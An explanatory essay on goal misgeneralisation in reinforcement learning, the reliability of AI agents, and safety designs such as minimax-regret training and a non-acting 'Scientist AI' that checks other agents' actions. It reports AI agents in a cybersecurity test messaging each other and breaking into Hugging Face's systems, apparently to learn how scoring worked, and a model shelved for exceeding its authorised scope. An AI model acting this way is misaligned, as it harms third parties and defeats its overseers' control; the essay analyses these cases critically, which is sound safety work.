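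The best-known demonstration is a program trained to play the game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained it on a wide variety of computer-generated levels, in which the coin was always at the far right and only reaching it earned points. When they moved the coin, the program still dodged enemies and obstacles competently but ran past the coin to the end of the level, so its abilities had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues also considered whether it was heading for the wall beside the coin's usual place, but further tests supported the simpler explanation that it had learned to move right.

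Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the program to find them anywhere. A little variety can therefore be enough, but it has to separate the coin from the end of the level. The different obstacles in the original levels had not helped because the coin was always at the end.

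Friedl and colleagues describe training as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both under all the training conditions. If a training method may produce any system that is capable under those conditions, it may produce one that pursues the unintended goal under other conditions. They prove that this can happen but do not show that it is likely.

The risk remains even if a few training examples separate the two goals. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, consider a mouse looking for cheese that is usually in one corner of a maze. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes and that the mouse can score at most 1 in each maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the average score is within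 0.02 of the best possible, it could therefore produce this mouse. The mouse could then lose as much as 0.9 on average if the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later mazes.

Their remedy is to keep choosing the training mazes in which the mouse has the most regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so it keeps getting those mazes until it learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within a small margin of the best by this standard is within the same margin of optimal for any mix of the available mazes. In their experiments, methods based on this idea misgeneralised less than ordinary training, though they didn't always find such a policy. The guarantee also holds only if the trainer can generate mazes where the cheese has moved and reward the mouse correctly in them.

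Developers now train most advanced systems in several stages, which raises the question of what happens to goals learned early. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small networks to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned to seek one object and then another. The researchers then put each network in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it went to first.

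The networks' training didn't cover how to choose between two objects, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of a network's choices, and the scores correctly predicted its choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The networks still favoured features of the first goal after the second stage of training, even when those features were no longer part of the goal. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change what the network preferred.

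It is harder to predict which features a network will come to prefer without studying its training. Brown and Young's networks relied more on shape than on colour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found the opposite preference in a program trained to find a yellow line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts a network's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. These are small networks in simple mazes, so the results may not carry over to language models, but they are a reason not to assume that the last stage of training determines a system's goal.

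With language models, it can be hard to tell the goal people want from the goal training rewards. Friedl and colleagues imagine a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether code is correct. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "say what is true" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers only when the code contains a fault the engineer would miss. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how language-model agents fail, warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and that in a long task even a small difference in goals can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. One remedy is to check each step of a model's reasoning, but according to the survey, the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics and doesn't show that such checks reveal a wrong goal.

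### Capable half the time

Even a system with the right goal and a good model may succeed too rarely for anyone to depend on it. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a *time horizon* for each model, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success, but only about three hours for 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In June, it published figures for a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not consider them robust.

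An 80% success rate is still low for many purposes. If failures are independent, a model with this success rate has only a one in three chance of completing five three-hour tasks in a row. METR fits its data with a logistic curve, in which success declines smoothly with the logarithm of task length. Extending the curve through the two published points gives 90% success on tasks of about an hour, and 99% only on tasks of about four minutes. This is a rough extrapolation, and the true figures could be quite different. But it illustrates that the tasks a model can complete as reliably as a hospital would want may be much shorter than the task length reported as its headline figure.

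How much reliability matters depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who can test a model's code in a minute may be happy with a model that succeeds half the time. Someone who asks it to delete files needs it to be more reliable, because they may be unable to recover a file deleted by mistake.

The horizon also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A model may fail a task because it misunderstood how something worked or because it was pursuing something else. A model that completes a task may still have taken unauthorised actions along the way.

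### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their cybersecurity skills entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

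The agents had no authority to enter another company's systems. Their causal knowledge did not prevent the intrusion and probably made it possible, since a system that couldn't predict the effects of its actions would have had trouble getting in. If METR is right about the motive, the agents also used one outcome as a means to another, which is typical of choosing actions for their consequences.

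But the incident was not an experiment, so testing whether learning about the scoring was the agents' reason for breaking in would require giving similar agents that information in a sealed simulation and seeing whether they still tried to break in. The number of participants is weak evidence of how many agents had this aim, because the agents were in contact and some may have followed the others. It is also unclear whether they had learned the wrong goal. An agent that wants a high score may be pursuing exactly what its training rewarded, in which case the problem is the reward.

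The second case is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release, planned for October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

This is the clearest example of capability without reliability, because OpenAI held back a new flagship model over its conduct rather than a lack of ability. Staying within limits most of the time is not enough for a widely used system. A model that kept to its limits in 99.9% of a million daily tasks would still exceed them a thousand times a day.

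The test result alone is weak evidence about the model's agency. A model may exceed its limits because it misread them, because it lost track of them during a long task, or because it understood them but gave its task more weight. Only the last involves choosing to cross a known boundary. These causes also need different remedies. Clearer instructions might help a model that misread its limits but would do little for one that understood them.

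### Choosing when the causal model is uncertain

Relying less on any single causal model being right can make decisions more reliable. Suppose option A yields 10 if one model is true and nothing if another is, while option B yields 4 either way.

| | First model true | Second model true | Average at equal odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
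| Option B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

Someone who thinks the models equally likely and wants the highest average should choose A. Under a *max-min* rule, one compares the worst cases and chooses B. This rule is useful when nobody knows how likely each model is, because it doesn't require an estimate. If the models are equally likely, choosing B gives an average result 1 lower than choosing A.

A different cautious rule, minimising the largest regret, favours A here because someone who chooses A can miss out on at most 4, compared with 6 for B. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this rule in training and show that training for the best worst-case payoff can still produce the wrong goal. If the cheese is out of reach in some mazes, every mouse scores nothing there, so a mouse that looks for cheese and one that goes to the corner have the same worst-case payoff.

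Causal knowledge helps a cautious decision-maker by reducing the number of models to guard against. If an experiment rules out the model in which option A yields nothing, A becomes the better choice even in the worst case.

Causal knowledge can raise the recovery rate that a cautious choice guarantees, or show that the choice was wrong. The hospital's records fitted two causal graphs. If severity affected who got the treatment, 75% of patients would recover if everyone were treated and 60% if nobody were. If the treatment caused a complication, the rates would be 66% and 72%. A max-min rule, which picks the option with the best worst case, favours treating everyone, because at least 66% would then recover, compared with 60% if nobody were treated. If the hospital learns that severity came before treatment, it can discard the second graph and count on a recovery rate of 75%. If it learns instead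 that the second graph is right, it should stop the treatment.

A decision-maker can be more uncertain about some things than others. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) describe a household robot that can predict its own movements and the behaviour of objects fairly well, but not the behaviour of people. Their framework lets the robot use ordinary probabilities for the objects and a set of possible probabilities for the people. The robot learns from repeated decisions, and Appel and Kosoy measure its regret against the best payoff it could have guaranteed in the worst case.

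In one version of the problem, this regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 times as many rounds the average regret per round is about a tenth as large. When people turn out to be harmless, the robot also does at least about as well as the guarantee requires. However, Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, so their result shows what is possible in principle more than what a robot could do now.

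A max-min rule requires less exploration, because a system can act acceptably without first finding out which model is true. But the system still chooses actions for their consequences, and the rule's guarantee covers only the payoffs the system has been given. If the payoffs in the table measured occupied beds, option B would guarantee only four occupied beds. The rule is also useless if the list of models includes one under which every option is equally disastrous, so someone still has to decide which models are too far-fetched to include.

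### A scientist that doesn't act

A more radical proposal is to separate causal knowledge from action altogether. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals. They think agency is dangerous only when it combines three components: intelligence, goal-directedness, and *affordances*, the range of actions open to a system. Their system would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

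The system would have two parts. A *world model* would generate causal theories to explain the data, and an *inference machine* would use these theories to estimate how likely an answer is. The system would average the theories' predictions, weighting each theory by how well it fits the data and how briefly it can be stated.

One intended use is to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and two theories fit the data equally well. The shorter one predicts no harm, while the other takes three more bits to state and predicts harm with probability 0.9. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, the shorter theory gets 8/9 of the total weight and the longer one 1/9, so the estimated probability of harm is 0.9 ÷ 9, or 0.1. A hospital that accepted at most a 1% risk would block the action. A system that relied only on the shorter theory would allow it.

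The same method could help when the goal is uncertain. If an instruction has several plausible interpretations, the checker could reject an action even if it would be dangerous under only some of them. This goes beyond what a better causal model can do for an agent with a fixed goal, because it treats the intended goal as uncertain.

Predictions can affect the world, as when an election forecast changes how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking an AI system what would happen if it did not exist or its answer had no effect. A system that answers such questions correctly would have a causal model and some ability to reason about counterfactuals, but would not use either to choose actions. It would have much of the knowledge that causal agency requires without being a causal agent.

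Whether anyone can build such a system is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues argue that its training would have a single correct solution, which could be approximated more closely with more computing power. But they acknowledge that researchers have so far tested the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields. Friedl and colleagues note that their results about dishonest answers also apply to systems without agency. A question-answering system that learned from an engineer's verdicts could repeat the engineer's mistakes whether or not it had goals. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this by treating what people write as evidence about the truth, not as the truth itself. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, since it applies to training that doesn't favour any equally capable system over another. To succeed, the training method would have to favour the honest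 one.

A Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could repeatedly ask it what to do next to achieve a goal, carry out its answers, and tell it the results. They propose using another copy of the system to block dangerous requests, but say technical measures will not be enough without laws and security. A Scientist AI's causal knowledge could be used for any goal, just as an agent's can, so its safety would depend partly on who was using it.

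### How much agency useful work needs

The strongest practical objection is that many tasks need a system that acts. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) argue that the features that make agency useful also make it risky. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't specify every turn of the wheel, so the car has to form its own plans. It also has to brake for a child who runs into the road without waiting for human approval. These same abilities put the car partly outside human control.

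Chai and Railton also think that agency helps systems learn, because acting on an expectation shows whether it was right. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it improved as they removed human input.

Driving a taxi requires agency, but it doesn't follow that most useful work does. A system that estimates which of two drugs is more likely to work can leave the decision to a doctor. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could also design experiments for people to carry out. AlphaZero learned by playing games, where its mistakes harmed nobody, so its success is better evidence for learning by acting in a simulation than for learning by acting in a hospital. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network can learn a good deal about causes from records of other people's experiments, so a system does not have to act in order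 to learn about them.

However, leaving the action to people can be slow, and if they approve a thousand recommendations a day without reading them, the system is in effect making the decisions. An automatic checker would be faster, but Bengio and colleagues say it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

Developers can also build intermediate designs by restricting an agent to one field, limiting how far ahead it plans, or withholding access to anything it doesn't need. Bengio and colleagues think such narrow agents could be safe enough if their capabilities were limited, and give driving as an example. But these restrictions must themselves be reliable, and they can fail, as they did when supposedly isolated agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

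Chai and Railton go further, arguing that safety itself requires some autonomy. A child who obeyed every adult would be in danger from malicious ones, and an AI system completely controlled by a malicious user would be dangerous to others. They conclude that AI agents need to be able to recognise harm for themselves and govern their behaviour by ethical principles. They accept that this is risky, because AI systems lack the social instincts that humans evolved, and research on how to train these abilities is only beginning.

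Their argument is more convincing for refusing than for acting. A hospital's AI system that declines to give a lethal dose needs to judge what the dose would do, but it needs no power beyond what the hospital has given it. A system that overrides the doctors to give a treatment it thinks is better needs more power than that, and a mistake in its goal or causal model can harm the patient.
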